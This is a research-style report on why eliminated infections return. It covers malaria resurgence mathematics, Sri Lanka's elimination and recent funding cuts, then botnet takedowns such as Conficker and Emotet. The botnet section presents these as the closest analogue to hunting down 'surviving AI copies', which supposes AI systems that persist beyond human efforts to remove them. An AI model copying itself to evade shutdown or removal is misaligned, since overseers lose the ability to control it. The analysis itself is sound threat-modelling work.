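Calculating a reproduction number from a doubling time also requires the generation time, the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. In *Quantitative, model-based estimates of variability in the generation and serial intervals* (2016), Huber, Johnston and colleagues estimated it for falciparum malaria by adding up the stages of the parasite's cycle. Their estimates were 49 days when the first patient receives drugs and 102 days when the patient goes untreated.

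Doubling every five months requires an R of about 1.6 if the generation time is 102 days, but only about 1.25 if it is 49 days. So an epidemic of half a million cases could grow from every ten infections leading to between 12 and 16 new ones. These values are only a guide, because most of the Sri Lankan cases were vivax malaria, which becomes infectious sooner but also relapses later. Sri Lanka was also still treating patients and spraying around some outbreaks, and R would have been higher with no control at all.

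### How long the pressure has to last

Now suppose a country keeps up its measures and holds R at 0.8. Seventeen infections cause 13.6 new ones on average, those cause 10.9, and after n generations the expected number is 17 × 0.8ⁿ. This falls to 0.1 after about 23 generations, when the chance that any infection remains is at most one in ten.

The table converts generations into years with the estimates from Huber and colleagues:

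| R under control | Generations until 17 infections fall to 0.1 | Years, if patients get drugs | Years, if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 6.5 | 13.5 |

An R just below 1 therefore doesn't help a campaign with a deadline much. In *A sticky situation*, Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013) put the practical target for eliminating malaria at an R below 0.5.

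Some simple models had suggested that malaria might persist indefinitely even with R0 below 1, which would make all these times too short. Griffin (2016) tested this in *Is a reproduction number of one a threshold for Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, using two more detailed models fitted to data. With the best-fitting values, malaria died out locally in both models if R0 stayed below 1 for long enough.

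Infections are rare for most of the wait. At an R of 0.8, the original 17 infections lead to about 68 more, and half of those come in the first three generations. The last ten of the 23 generations produce only about three infections. If patients go untreated, those ten generations last almost three years. During that time, people would naturally conclude that the campaign was over, and they would often, but not always, be right.

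### When the last infections die out by chance

Even with R above 1, a few infections may die out by chance. One patient may recover before a mosquito bites them, and another may infect a mosquito that dies the next day.

A branching model can be used to calculate the odds that a few remaining infections restart an epidemic. It follows each infection and the infections it causes, like a family tree. This version assumes that the number of people each patient infects follows a geometric distribution, in which many patients infect nobody and a few infect many. If R, the average number of people each patient infects, is 2, then a third of patients infect nobody, 22% infect one person, 15% infect two, and so on.

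Let q be the chance that the whole family tree of one survivor eventually dies out. If the survivor infects nobody, that has already happened. If the survivor infects two people, both of their trees must die out, which has a chance of q × q. Adding up all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability, gives

q = 1 / (1 + R(1 − q))

The equation's solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the smaller one, 1/R, is correct when R is above 1. If there are n survivors and their trees are independent, all the trees die out with probability (1/R)ⁿ. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the same formula for new diseases that reach people.

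| Survivors | Chance that all die out, R = 1.5 | Chance that all die out, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 6 | 9% | 1.6% |
| 17 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

At an R of 1.5, a single surviving case probably won't start an epidemic, but six probably will. Sri Lanka had six known indigenous cases in 1963. It also had 11 imported cases, and each was another chance for an epidemic to start, though doctors can reduce that chance by treating travellers quickly.

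The odds change if infections spread more or less unevenly than the geometric distribution assumes, and *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* gives a general rule for such cases. At an R of 2, the chance that six survivors all die out is 1.6% under the geometric distribution. It rises to 7% under a more uneven distribution (a negative binomial with dispersion 0.5) and falls below 0.01% if the number of people each patient infects varies much less (a Poisson distribution). Mosquitoes bite some people far more than others, so malaria is probably closer to the uneven case. That would make extinction by luck more likely, but still too unlikely to rely on.

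The survivors' location also matters. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues write in *Towards the endgame and beyond* (2013) that the last infections tend to be in remote places, conflict zones, poor communities and migrant groups that the campaign has overlooked. If R was 4 in the Sri Lankan jungle, six survivors there had only about a one in 4,000 chance of dying out, whatever the national average was.

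### Dormant infections and false silence

The calculations so far assume that a survivor is infectious now, but someone with a dormant infection may become infectious later or never. *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* gives a formula for this case. The chance that a dormant infection fails to restart the epidemic is the chance that it never becomes active, plus the chance that it does become active multiplied by 1/R.

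In the hypothetical yaws village, 15 people with latent infections got no penicillin, and a fifth of them would relapse. At an R of 1.5, the formula gives each latent infection a 93% chance (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67) of not restarting the epidemic. The chance that none of the 15 restarts it is only 36%, and at an R of 2 it is 21%.

Dormancy also makes a lack of cases much weaker evidence that the infection has gone. Suppose ten people in a village have latent yaws, nobody has sores, and a fifth of such infections relapse at an even pace over five years. Even if health workers find every sore, the village has about a two in three chance of going a year without a case, and more than a one in four chance of going three years, the period that WHO's 1960 committee required before calling yaws eradicated. The committee also required blood tests of children under five, but these would not reveal latent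 infections in older people.

Vivax malaria causes the same problem over a shorter time. Mehra and Taylor (2026), in *Superinfection and the hypnozoite reservoir for Plasmodium vivax*, built a branching model that includes the dormant parasites. In their model, an infectious bite leaves an average of 2.7 dormant parasites that later become active, after 170 days on average. Without treatment, about a quarter of the people bitten still carry at least one dormant parasite after one year, and about 4% do after two. The wait can be longer elsewhere. *Plasmodium vivax genetic diversity and heterozygosity in blood samples and resulting oocysts* reports that strains from temperate regions may take months or years to relapse.

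Mehra and Taylor then modeled a nearly perfect campaign in an isolated community of 500 people. Everyone takes the drugs, all parasites in the blood die, and transmission stops until every infected mosquito has died. Only some dormant parasites survive. Even so, elimination was likely only in a narrow range of settings, where many people had carried no dormant parasites before the campaign. The model leaves out routine treatment of patients, which would improve the odds, but it also assumes that the campaign reaches everyone, which no real campaign does.

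*The Potential Elimination of Plasmodium vivax Malaria by Relapse Treatment* fitted a model to records from a part of north-west India with little malaria. The model predicted elimination within a decade if 65% of infected people received treatment that worked against the dormant stage, which causes relapses.

A lack of reported cases can be misleading even when the parasite does not lie dormant. Huber and colleagues estimate that when a person without symptoms passes falciparum malaria to someone who falls ill, health workers find the second person first about a quarter of the time, even if they are actively testing people. The first detected case of an outbreak may therefore come from an infection that nobody has noticed.

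### Why effort falls as cases become rare

Finding each case gets more expensive as cases become rarer. In 1999, 16.7% of the blood slides in Sri Lanka contained malaria parasites, so laboratories examined about six slides for each case they found. By 2010 the share had fallen to 0.1%, so they examined about 1,000 slides per case. If the cost of a slide stayed the same, the cost of finding a case rose almost 170-fold.

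The other costs don't fall in proportion to the number of patients either. Abeyasinghe and colleagues report that Sri Lanka still had 2,113 full-time malaria workers in 2009, only 29% fewer than in 2004, although it was recording a few hundred cases a year. A finance minister could easily see this as waste. Karunaweera and colleagues note that malaria control also had to compete for money with the control of dengue, which was making more people ill.

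The visible benefit shrinks at the same time, because finding fewer cases means treating fewer patients. A programme's success therefore makes people less willing to pay for it, which Cohen and colleagues call the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox. Households have less reason to put up with spraying or injections for a disease they no longer see, and donors tire of funding the work.

The less visible benefit of curing a case, a lower chance that the disease comes back, grows as fewer survivors remain. With six survivors and an R of 1.5, the disease has a 91% chance of coming back. Finding and curing one of them lowers that to 87%. But if only one survivor is left, curing that person lowers the chance from 33% to zero. The last case is the most expensive to find and the most valuable to cure, and nobody can tell from the case count that it was the last.

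Klepac and colleagues describe how programmes facing rising costs are tempted to switch from treating everyone to treating only the places where the disease remains. This can save a lot of money, but it is risky if the switch comes too early or the search for remaining cases is poor. Two animal diseases, rinderpest and foot-and-mouth, came back after countries stopped vaccinating too soon.

Still, those who want to stop sometimes have a good reason. India spent about $2.5 billion of its own money on eliminating polio, and Klepac and colleagues point out that spending some of it on clean water and sanitation could have prevented other infections. Continuing a search makes sense only if the expected damage from a resurgence exceeds the good the same money could do elsewhere. That comparison is hard to make fairly because people are already sick with other diseases, while the resurgence may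 never happen.

### When easing off is safe

Not every country has to keep spraying forever, because economic development can lower R0 itself. According to Smith and colleagues, screens, closed eaves and tin roofs keep mosquitoes away from sleeping people, drainage and paved roads remove breeding sites, and people move to cities, where there are fewer malaria mosquitoes per person. Malaria was already declining in Britain and parts of the United States in the second half of the 19th century, long before DDT.

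Better houses can have a large effect because a mosquito has to bite twice to transmit malaria, once to pick up the parasite and once to pass it on. The formula for R0 therefore squares the biting rate, so halving that rate cuts R0 to a quarter. If R0 is 1.6, reducing bites by a little over a fifth brings it below 1. But if R0 is 1,000, bites have to fall by about 97%, which better houses alone are unlikely to achieve.

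Good health care can also keep malaria out after spraying ends, even where treatment alone could not have driven it out. In the model by Smith and colleagues, people lose their immunity once malaria has been gone for some years, so nearly everyone who catches it falls ill and seeks treatment. Prompt treatment then cures most patients before they infect many mosquitoes. In their simulations, malaria returned if spraying stopped before immunity had faded. Losing immunity can therefore help a country if patients get treatment fast enough, but in Sri Lanka it probably made the epidemic worse.

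There is good evidence that transmission can fall this far. Smith and colleagues cite records from 30 countries that had eliminated malaria, with about 250,000 imported cases and only about 5,000 local ones. They estimate an average R of about 0.04, and say the true figure is probably lower because many imported cases go unreported. But doctors were still treating patients and health workers were still investigating outbreaks, so the estimate shows only that these countries could do without most of their spraying, not that they could drop the remaining measures.

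Cohen and colleagues expect lasting changes of this kind to take many decades, and advise countries to keep up control until the potential for transmission has gone. A country could cautiously test whether it has gone by stopping spraying in one district first, continuing to search for cases there, and counting how many local infections follow each imported one.

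## How often does malaria return, and which places have kept it out?

Sri Lanka's epidemic was one of many. Cohen and colleagues found 75 times, in 61 countries, when malaria rose again after control measures had reduced it. The earliest began in Spain in 1936 and the latest in Panama in 2001.

### Seventy-five resurgences

In August 2011 the researchers searched PubMed, Web of Knowledge, Scopus and WHO's databases for articles in English, French or Spanish that mentioned malaria together with words such as "resurgence" or "re-emergence". This search and the reference lists of the articles it found produced 927 separate records, of which the researchers read 393 in full and kept 208. They defined resurgence as a sustained rise in malaria after successful control, which excluded short outbreaks such as one in Jamaica 44 years after the island had eliminated the disease.

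Thirty-eight of the 75 resurgences in their table began in the 1960s or 1970s, as the global eradication programme stalled and then ended.

Two reviewers sorted every cause that anyone had suggested. Most resurgences had several, so the shares add up to far more than 100%:

| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakened control programme** | 68 | 91% |
| Shortage of money or supplies | 37 | 49% |
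| Complacency or poor work | 32 | 43% |
| War or disaster | 17 | 23% |
| Deliberate halt | 17 | 23% |
| **Conditions that favoured transmission more** | 44 | 59% |
| Movement of people or mosquitoes | 32 | 43% |
| **Resistance to insecticides or drugs** | 24 | 32% |

The review's abstract reports 39 resurgences with a shortage of money, but its main text reports 37. Either figure is more than half of the 68 cases in which a programme had weakened.

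Only 17 of the resurgences followed a deliberate halt, and many of these halts ended pilot projects in Africa that were never meant to last. At Garki in Nigeria, a pilot cut the share of people carrying the parasite to below 5%, but the share soon returned to about 50%. Sri Lanka's decision to stop spraying was fairly unusual. More often, malaria returned after a programme ran short of money or was carried out badly.

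However, success could lead to cuts in funding and staff. Donors phased out their malaria aid to Thailand in 1970, after the share of blood slides with parasites had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years, the share had risen to 8.0%. In Swaziland (now Eswatini), malaria no longer seemed a public health problem by the end of the 1950s. The programme shrank from 36 staff to seven, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

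The evidence for most of these causes is thin. Cohen and colleagues counted 273 suggested causes, but only 45 came with an in-depth analysis. Of those 45, 27 were weakened programmes, 15 were conditions for transmission and three were resistance. They point out that weakened programmes are still the most common suggested cause when only these 45 better-supported claims are counted.

That is some reassurance, but the 91% is best read as a count of what people blamed. People who write about an epidemic afterwards can nearly always find something the programme did badly, and they rarely look for the same faults in places where malaria stayed low. Staff of a national programme may instead prefer to blame the weather or the mosquitoes, which could bias the figure in the other direction.

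### India, Zanzibar and Mauritius

India's malaria cases fell from about 100 million a year in the early 20th century to about 100,000 in 1965. The campaign weakened because the United States stopped supplying DDT and India could neither buy nor make enough to replace it. In 1965–66 the country was more than 30% short. Cases reached 6 million by 1976.

That was a 60-fold rise in 11 years, doubling about every 22 months, compared with about every five months in Sri Lanka. Malaria may have grown more slowly in India because the country still had most of its DDT. Many of India's mosquitoes resisted DDT, but Cohen and colleagues regard resistance as a secondary cause of the rise because DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were available.

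In Zanzibar, WHO-supported spraying cut the share of people with malaria from 76% in 1957 to below 5% in 1967. Sheikh Karume, the islands' president, then suspended the programme because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973, 54% of people on Unguja, the main island, had malaria.

Zanzibar had a second resurgence two decades later. The American aid agency USAID ended a malaria project there with about $1 million unspent, because people considered it a failure. On Pemba, the other large island, the share of people infected rose from 23% in 1989 to more than 60% in 1994. This rise suggests that the project had been limiting malaria, though it may have looked like a failure because the disease was still common.

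Mauritius had gone further than either, since it already had a certificate of elimination. Officials then stopped regular testing and cut back mosquito control. A natural disaster set off a resurgence in 1975 that lasted until 1982.

India and Zanzibar still had a lot of malaria when their programmes weakened. In Zanzibar, up to one person in 20 carried the parasite, so it was unlikely to die out by chance. In Mauritius, the infection had probably come back from abroad. A country can therefore find every case and still have a resurgence if it stops watching for imported infections while its mosquitoes can still spread them.

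### How often is it safe to ease off?

The 75 resurgences don't show how often malaria returns, because Cohen and colleagues searched only for places where it came back. A country that cut its programme and had no resurgence would not be on their list.

If the 68 programmes where malaria resurged were among 100 that had weakened, the risk of resurgence would be 68%, but if they were among 668, it would be about 10%. The review is equally consistent with both. It could also have missed resurgences in countries with little testing for malaria.

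A better estimate would follow every programme that eased off. Cohen and colleagues had no list of these, but they offer a comparison with 50 programmes that other researchers had identified as having eliminated malaria, most of them during the global eradication campaign. Only four of the 50 appear among the later resurgences: Armenia, Mauritius, South Korea and the republics of the former Soviet Union.

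Four out of 50 is 8%, although the exact share depends on how one counts the Soviet entry, which covers several countries. A return of malaria is therefore far from inevitable once a country has reached zero. However, this share doesn't measure the risk of easing off, because many of the other 46 programmes may have kept up much of their work.

Accounts mainly blame officials for relaxing after success in only one of the four exceptions, Mauritius. In the former Soviet republics, malaria returned after the Soviet Union collapsed and its support for malaria control ended. Wars in Azerbaijan and Tajikistan disrupted the control work that remained. In South Korea, malaria returned 14 years after elimination, probably when infected mosquitoes crossed the demilitarised zone from North Korea.

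Most obviously, the 50 programmes all reached zero, which Sri Lanka had not done in 1963. Many of them probably also started with conditions less favourable to malaria. Wealth seems to explain less than one might expect. Cohen and colleagues report that countries now trying to eliminate malaria have, on average, almost the same income per person as the countries that succeeded in the 1960s and stayed free of it. Taiwan stayed free although its conditions strongly favoured malaria and it had relied on foreign money to fight the disease.

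Continued vigilance probably also helped keep malaria out. The list of 50 doesn't separate programmes that kept searching for cases from those that stopped, so it can't show how many would have stayed free of malaria without searching. The list is much stronger evidence for ending general spraying after elimination than for ending surveillance.

Cohen and colleagues suggest treating malaria control like childhood vaccination, which countries plan and pay for every year even when the diseases it prevents are rare. Vaccination can also lapse, because parents who no longer see a disease may decide not to vaccinate their children. But many countries have kept coverage high for decades.

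More countries have eliminated malaria since the review. WHO has certified 47 countries and one territory as malaria-free, including Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste in 2025, according to *Malaria Progress Stalls As Mosquitoes Evolve And Funding Falls* (Cullinan, 2026). Suriname is also on the review's list of 75 resurgences, for one that lasted from 1992 to 2001, so a country can still eliminate malaria after a resurgence. Sri Lanka did too, but took much longer.

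### Sri Lanka's second attempt

Malaria remained common in Sri Lanka for three decades after the epidemic of 1967–69. In 1996 the Anti-Malaria Campaign switched from spraying everywhere to concentrating on high-risk areas. WHO reports that cases rose from 142,294 in 1995 to 264,549 in 1999. The switch may have contributed to the rise, but by 1999 most of the malaria was in the north, where a civil war made all health work difficult.

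Then cases fell 68% between 2000 and 2001. Premaratne, Wickremasinghe and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked on the programme, describe it in *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka*. Mobile clinics tested and treated people in remote villages, and teams monitored mosquitoes at more than 50 sites and sprayed where the risk was highest. From 2003 the Global Fund, an international organisation that pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, also helped fund the programme. The war lasted until 2009, but according to *Sri Lankans vigilant after bidding farewell to malaria* (Cousins, 2017), the rebels were also catching malaria, so they never opposed the health workers.

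By 2004 the country had fewer than one malaria case per 1,000 people, low enough by WHO's standards to start preparing for elimination. The campaign waited until 2008 to begin because it could not work freely in the war zones. In the 1960s, by contrast, the country had moved to the next phase as soon as its figures looked good enough.

| Year | Malaria cases | Blood slides examined |
|---|---|---|
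| 1999 | 264,549 | 1,582,111 |
| 2005 | 1,640 | 973,861 |
| 2011 | 124 indigenous | 994,546 |
| 2012 | 23 indigenous | 948,250 |
| 2013 | 0 indigenous | 988,659 |
| 2015 | 0 indigenous | 1,142,466 |

The country's last indigenous case was in October 2012, but its laboratories examined about 20% more slides in 2015 than in 2012. In 2015 they examined more than 30,000 slides for each of the 36 imported cases recorded that year.

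Even so, the programme was testing only about 5% of the population a year. According to Karunaweera and colleagues, in the early 1960s it had tested more than the 5–10% that WHO recommended. The programme had since become better at choosing whom to test and at responding to each case. Health workers sought out high-risk groups, and from 2008 they investigated every case.

They also knew where most of the remaining malaria was. Of the 124 indigenous cases in 2011, 99 were in members of the security forces, many of them stationed in forests in the former war zones. The army kept its malaria patients in barracks until they had finished 14 days of primaquine, which prevents relapses, and then let them go home on sick leave. The last infections in 1963 had also been in the jungle, but the campaign had lost track of some of them.

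Sri Lanka's success does not show which of these measures mattered most. Health care had improved since the 1960s, and the end of the war opened up the last areas with malaria. But the country still had the same main mosquito and the same forests, and it eliminated malaria without spraying every house.

### What Sri Lanka has kept doing

WHO certified Sri Lanka free of malaria in September 2016, almost four years after the last indigenous case. Much of the anti-malaria work continued because the mosquitoes remained and travellers still brought in the parasite.

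Seneviratne, Fernando and colleagues (2024) explain Sri Lanka's current rules in *An epidemiological analysis of severe imported malaria infections in Sri Lanka*. Within 48 hours of finding a patient, health workers start looking for mosquitoes within about a kilometre. They test people who travelled with the patient. Unless the patient fell ill within a week of arriving, they also test the neighbours, in case the infection was local. Two weeks later they test again to check whether the patient has infected anyone. Vivax patients have monthly blood tests for a year in case they relapse.

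The campaign also gives free preventive drugs to gem traders, pilgrims and others travelling to countries with malaria. It tests returning peacekeepers and some groups of migrants when they arrive, and retests them within two weeks if the first result is negative.

From 2013 to 2023 Sri Lanka recorded 532 imported malaria cases, about one a week. The yearly number fell from 95 in 2013 to 25 in 2021, then rose to 62 in 2023. In that period only one person caught malaria from a mosquito inside the country, and one other caught it from a blood transfusion.

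In December 2018 a Sri Lankan man fell ill with malaria after spending a night at a construction site where an Indian worker also had the disease. Health officials call this an "introduced" case, meaning that mosquitoes spread the infection directly from an imported case. Because of the worker's illness, health teams had already started checking the site for mosquitoes and controlling them five days before the second patient was diagnosed. Premaratne and colleagues credit this system with preventing further spread.

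With all the testing, treatment and mosquito control in place, 532 imported cases led to one introduced case, a reproduction number of about 0.002. Luck also helped, because most imported cases in 2013–15 were in areas where the main mosquito is rare or absent. WHO warns that more tourists or foreign workers in the dry zone could change this.

Malaria is now so rare that doctors no longer expect it, which can delay diagnosis. Seneviratne and colleagues compared 29 patients who had severe falciparum malaria with 165 who had milder cases. Both groups went to a doctor about equally soon, but the median time from that first visit to a diagnosis was four days for the severe cases and one day for the others. A seaman back from Africa saw three doctors, the last of whom suspected dengue, before a hospital diagnosed his malaria. Most patients with severe malaria recovered, but one died in 2023, the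 country's first malaria death since elimination.

Funding could also become a problem again. In 2017 Jacob Kumaresan, then WHO's representative in Sri Lanka, told Cousins that officials might ask, "Why should I give you money?" when there was no malaria, as had happened 50 years earlier. So far the programme has survived. WHO's *Driven to End Malaria* (April 2026) reported that there had been no indigenous cases since 2012 and that the country was still searching for cases and monitoring mosquitoes.

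### Funding cuts since 2025

Many other countries have recently had to cut their malaria work, whether or not they were close to elimination. In February 2025 the US government announced that it was ending 86% of USAID's programmes, according to *African leaders and regional institutions*, a commentary on the cuts. CIDRAP News' *‘We are worried’* cites an analysis that the government ended 80% of the agency's malaria awards. CEPS (2025), a European think tank, reports that the funding freezes disrupted 40% of planned mosquito net distributions and 30% of campaigns to give people preventive drugs.

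The total American contribution to malaria funding fell from $1.45 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *Malaria cases and deaths rose in 2025 as funding gaps persisted* (2026). That was more than half of the drop in worldwide malaria funding, which fell 10.8%, from $3.98 billion to $3.55 billion. The US government had also proposed cutting its main malaria programme, the President's Malaria Initiative, by almost half in 2026, but the programme kept its budget of $795 million.

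In its latest World Malaria Report, published on 9 December 2026, WHO estimates that there were 287 million cases and 634,000 deaths in 2025, about 9 million more cases and 6,000 more deaths than in 2024. Funding covered 38% of what WHO thinks countries needed, according to its press release, which allAfrica (2026) republished.

These totals don't yet show a large worldwide resurgence, since cases rose by about 3% and deaths by 1%. About 94% of cases are in Africa, where the population grows by more than 2% a year, so population growth could explain much of the increase. Cullinan reports that Ethiopia and Nigeria had the largest rises, while cases fell substantially in Madagascar, Malawi and Pakistan. Comparing years is also difficult because WHO revises its old estimates. It previously estimated 282 million cases for 2024, but a rise of 9 million to 287 million implies a revised figure of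 about 278 million.

Zimbabwe has had a much clearer resurgence. Save the Children's *Aid cuts threaten Zimbabwe’s malaria gains, with cases and deaths surging* (2026) gives the health ministry's figures for roughly the first 15 weeks of each year:

| Year | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17,539 | 34 |
| 2025 | 36,421 | 85 |
| 2026 | 65,399 | 174 |

Malaria rose two seasons in a row after years of successful control, which meets the definition that Cohen and colleagues used. Save the Children blames the end of a large USAID malaria project that was due to run until 2026. Its closure led to shortages of nets, delays in mosquito control and weaker surveillance. The charity was one of the project's four partners, so it knew the work well but also had an interest in defending it.

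The cuts probably don't explain the whole rise. Cases had already doubled by mid-April 2025, about two months after the US announcement, when many households would still have had their existing nets. The year 2024 is also a low baseline, because cases had fallen 77% from the year before. Rain was also unusually heavy. In allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), the South African malaria researcher Jaishree Raman writes that floods in early 2026 drove up cases in Zimbabwe, Mozambique and South Africa.

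South Africa helps separate the effect of weather from that of aid cuts, because it pays for almost all of its own malaria programme. Cases in the province of Mpumalanga were four times as high in January 2026 as a year earlier, according to Terra Daily's *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa*. Some of those infections may have come from neighbouring countries that had lost aid, but the weather clearly matters.

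In northern Zambia, more people were going to hospital with malaria, and a researcher there told CIDRAP News that the likely reason was a lack of money to continue indoor spraying. At some clinics in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the malaria death rate in January 2026 was triple the rate a year earlier. A doctor who works in the region blames severe shortages of drugs that USAID had supplied. These are local reports, and nobody yet has a reliable count of deaths caused by the cuts.

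Modelled estimates are much larger than the increases reported so far. The Malaria Atlas Project's *MAP Study Highlights Impact of Threatened Malaria Funding Cuts* describes a study estimating that a fully funded President's Malaria Initiative would prevent 13.6 million cases and 104,000 deaths in 27 African countries in 2025. The recorded increase of 6,000 deaths doesn't contradict this, because the model compares full American support with none, and most of the money continued. *Malaria Resurgence Could Kill Nearly One Million by 2030* (Anderson, 2025) reports a projection of 990,000 extra deaths by 2030. Whether deaths come close to that number will depend on how much of the lost money governments and other donors replace.

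Malaria programmes face drug resistance and a spreading mosquito species as well as funding problems. WHO has confirmed or suspects partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria drugs, in ten African countries. *Anopheles stephensi*, a mosquito that thrives in cities, has reached nine African countries. But 25 countries now give children malaria vaccines, which no programme had in the 1960s.

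Funding cuts may affect countries that were close to elimination differently from those with a lot of malaria. Raman writes that the Global Fund has cut its grants for 2026–28 by 18% on average, and that elimination work is no longer a priority. Protecting the people most likely to die is a reasonable choice when there is less money, but it leaves less for finding the last cases where malaria is already rare. In Zimbabwe, more than a fifth of the population lived in malaria-free areas by 2023, and keeping those areas free depends on continuing to look for cases even though they are rare there.

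## Does malicious software come back after police takedowns?

Police and technology companies have spent years trying to remove malicious software from other people's computers. These efforts are the closest observed case of people hunting for every copy of a program that spreads between computers, so they are more relevant to surviving AI copies than malaria or yaws is. But the programs are much simpler than an AI model, and most need people to direct them.

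### What a takedown removes

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals can control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge (U.S. Department of Justice, *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2021). The criminals send instructions from control servers, which the infected computers find through domain names and other internet addresses. In a takedown, the authorities seize the servers and domains in one coordinated operation. They can then direct the infected computers to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, which only records which machines contact it.

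A takedown cuts the criminals off from the computers they infected. It doesn't necessarily clean those computers, catch the criminals or destroy their copies of the software. The infections, the criminals and the copies can each remain even if the other two are gone.

### Conficker: infected machines that nobody was using

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Late that month, Microsoft, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the domains the worm used. Two small errors in March let the attackers reach part of the botnet, the network of infected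 machines, again. In April they used it to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. They eventually abandoned the botnet.

Conficker kept spreading after its creators were cut off from it. Infected systems passed seven million in late October 2009, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material. Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, and Asghari and colleagues suggest that the worm had by then run out of vulnerable computers. Cutting off its creators had therefore not brought the worm's reproduction number below 1.

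After the peak, infections fell by a median of 37% a year across 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the working group contained the worm. If that number kept falling by 37% a year, it would take about 30 years to go from a million to one.

Infected machines, like malaria cases, are difficult to count. One computer can appear under many internet addresses, so the sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses in six weeks of late 2014. Asghari and colleagues corrected for this by comparing hourly counts.

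They also tested whether national clean-up centres helped. Countries including Germany, Australia and Japan had set up centres to tell internet providers which customers had infected machines. Infections fell no faster in those countries than elsewhere. The comparison could have missed a modest effect, because few countries had such centres, and staff in Germany said much of the country's work on Conficker came before its centre opened. Still, the centres clearly did not get the remaining machines cleaned up quickly.

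One possible reason is that internet providers saw little point in paying to clean up a botnet that nobody controlled. Customers could also hinder the cleanup. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports that one provider contacted the same customer 36 times. Each time, the customer said the computer was clean, but the infection kept returning.

The leftover Conficker infections were a warning sign even though no one was directing them, because a computer open to Conficker was often open to other malicious software. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap is 6% when the records are compared day by day, which is still high given that each program had infected only a small share of internet users.

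Nobody in charge of the effort declared Conficker finished. In 2010 the working group said its biggest failure was not getting infected computers cleaned, and it kept monitoring for years. Seven years after the outbreak, Conficker made up about a fifth of the malicious software that the security company Check Point detected among its British corporate customers, according to Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*. Nearly a decade after Conficker appeared, another security company, Trend Micro, still found it widespread on old versions of Windows that lacked the fix.

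### Emotet: operators without a botnet

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. It later became a service that let other criminals install their own software on infected computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

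This operation went much further than the one against Conficker. Police used Emotet's own update system to send the infected computers a file that cut them off from the criminals. On 25 April the file also began removing Emotet from roughly a million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*.

Emotet came back anyway. In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) writes that a few leftover emails went out in the weeks after the takedown and that he then saw nothing new until 15 November. The operators restarted by using another botnet, TrickBot, to install Emotet on computers that TrickBot already controlled (The Record, *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021).

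TrickBot had survived its own takedown. Companies had shut down 94% of its most important servers in October 2020, but by May 2021 it was the most common malicious software in Check Point's rankings, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021). Emotet had earlier helped spread TrickBot, and the police file removed only Emotet. Some of the computers that helped Emotet return may therefore have originally caught TrickBot from Emotet.

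The clean-up had removed most of the infected machines, but the people who ran Emotet were still free. They must also have kept the source code or something close to it, because they soon released new versions. Ladutska and colleagues write that Emotet had been "considered dead" for ten months. Officials had been more careful in January, when Eurojust and the US Justice Department said they had "disrupted" it. Independent researchers kept watching and noticed the return within days.

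After Emotet returned, it ran several campaigns of malicious email. By July 2023, the security company ESET found it inactive. Police may not have ended it, because in June 2024 they were still trying to identify its developer, whom they call "Odd", according to Dark Reading.

Qakbot is a second case in which cleaning the machines was not enough. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how authorities disrupted this network of more than 700,000 computers in August 2023 and deleted its code from victims' machines. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malicious software, later called the dismantling temporary. The department has charged the alleged leader but believes he is in Russia.

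### Returns since 2025

Three more networks have recently come back in less time than Emotet took:

| Network | Takedown | Active again | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 | About 10 months |
| Lumma Stealer | May 2025 | June 2025 | Weeks |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | November 2025 | About 6 months |
| StealC | June 2026 | By November 2026 | Less than 5 months |

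Lumma Stealer is a program that steals passwords and other private data, and its makers rent it to other criminals. The Record reports that Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025. The US government seized two of its domains on 19 May. The administrators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those a day later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information-Stealing Malware Operation* (2025). Microsoft took action against another 2,300 domains.

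Trend Micro's *Back to Business* (2025) reports that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level by July. The main developer was free to post on a criminal forum, where he wrote that police had wiped the server during the takedown but could not physically seize it because it was in a country outside their reach.

Lumma declined more that autumn, after somebody published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro reported that many customers moved to competitors, including StealC, but that Lumma's activity rose again from the week of 20 October. Exposing a few people therefore seems to have hurt Lumma more than seizing its domains did, although neither effect lasted long. Both observations come from one company's monitoring, which may not represent Lumma's activity everywhere.

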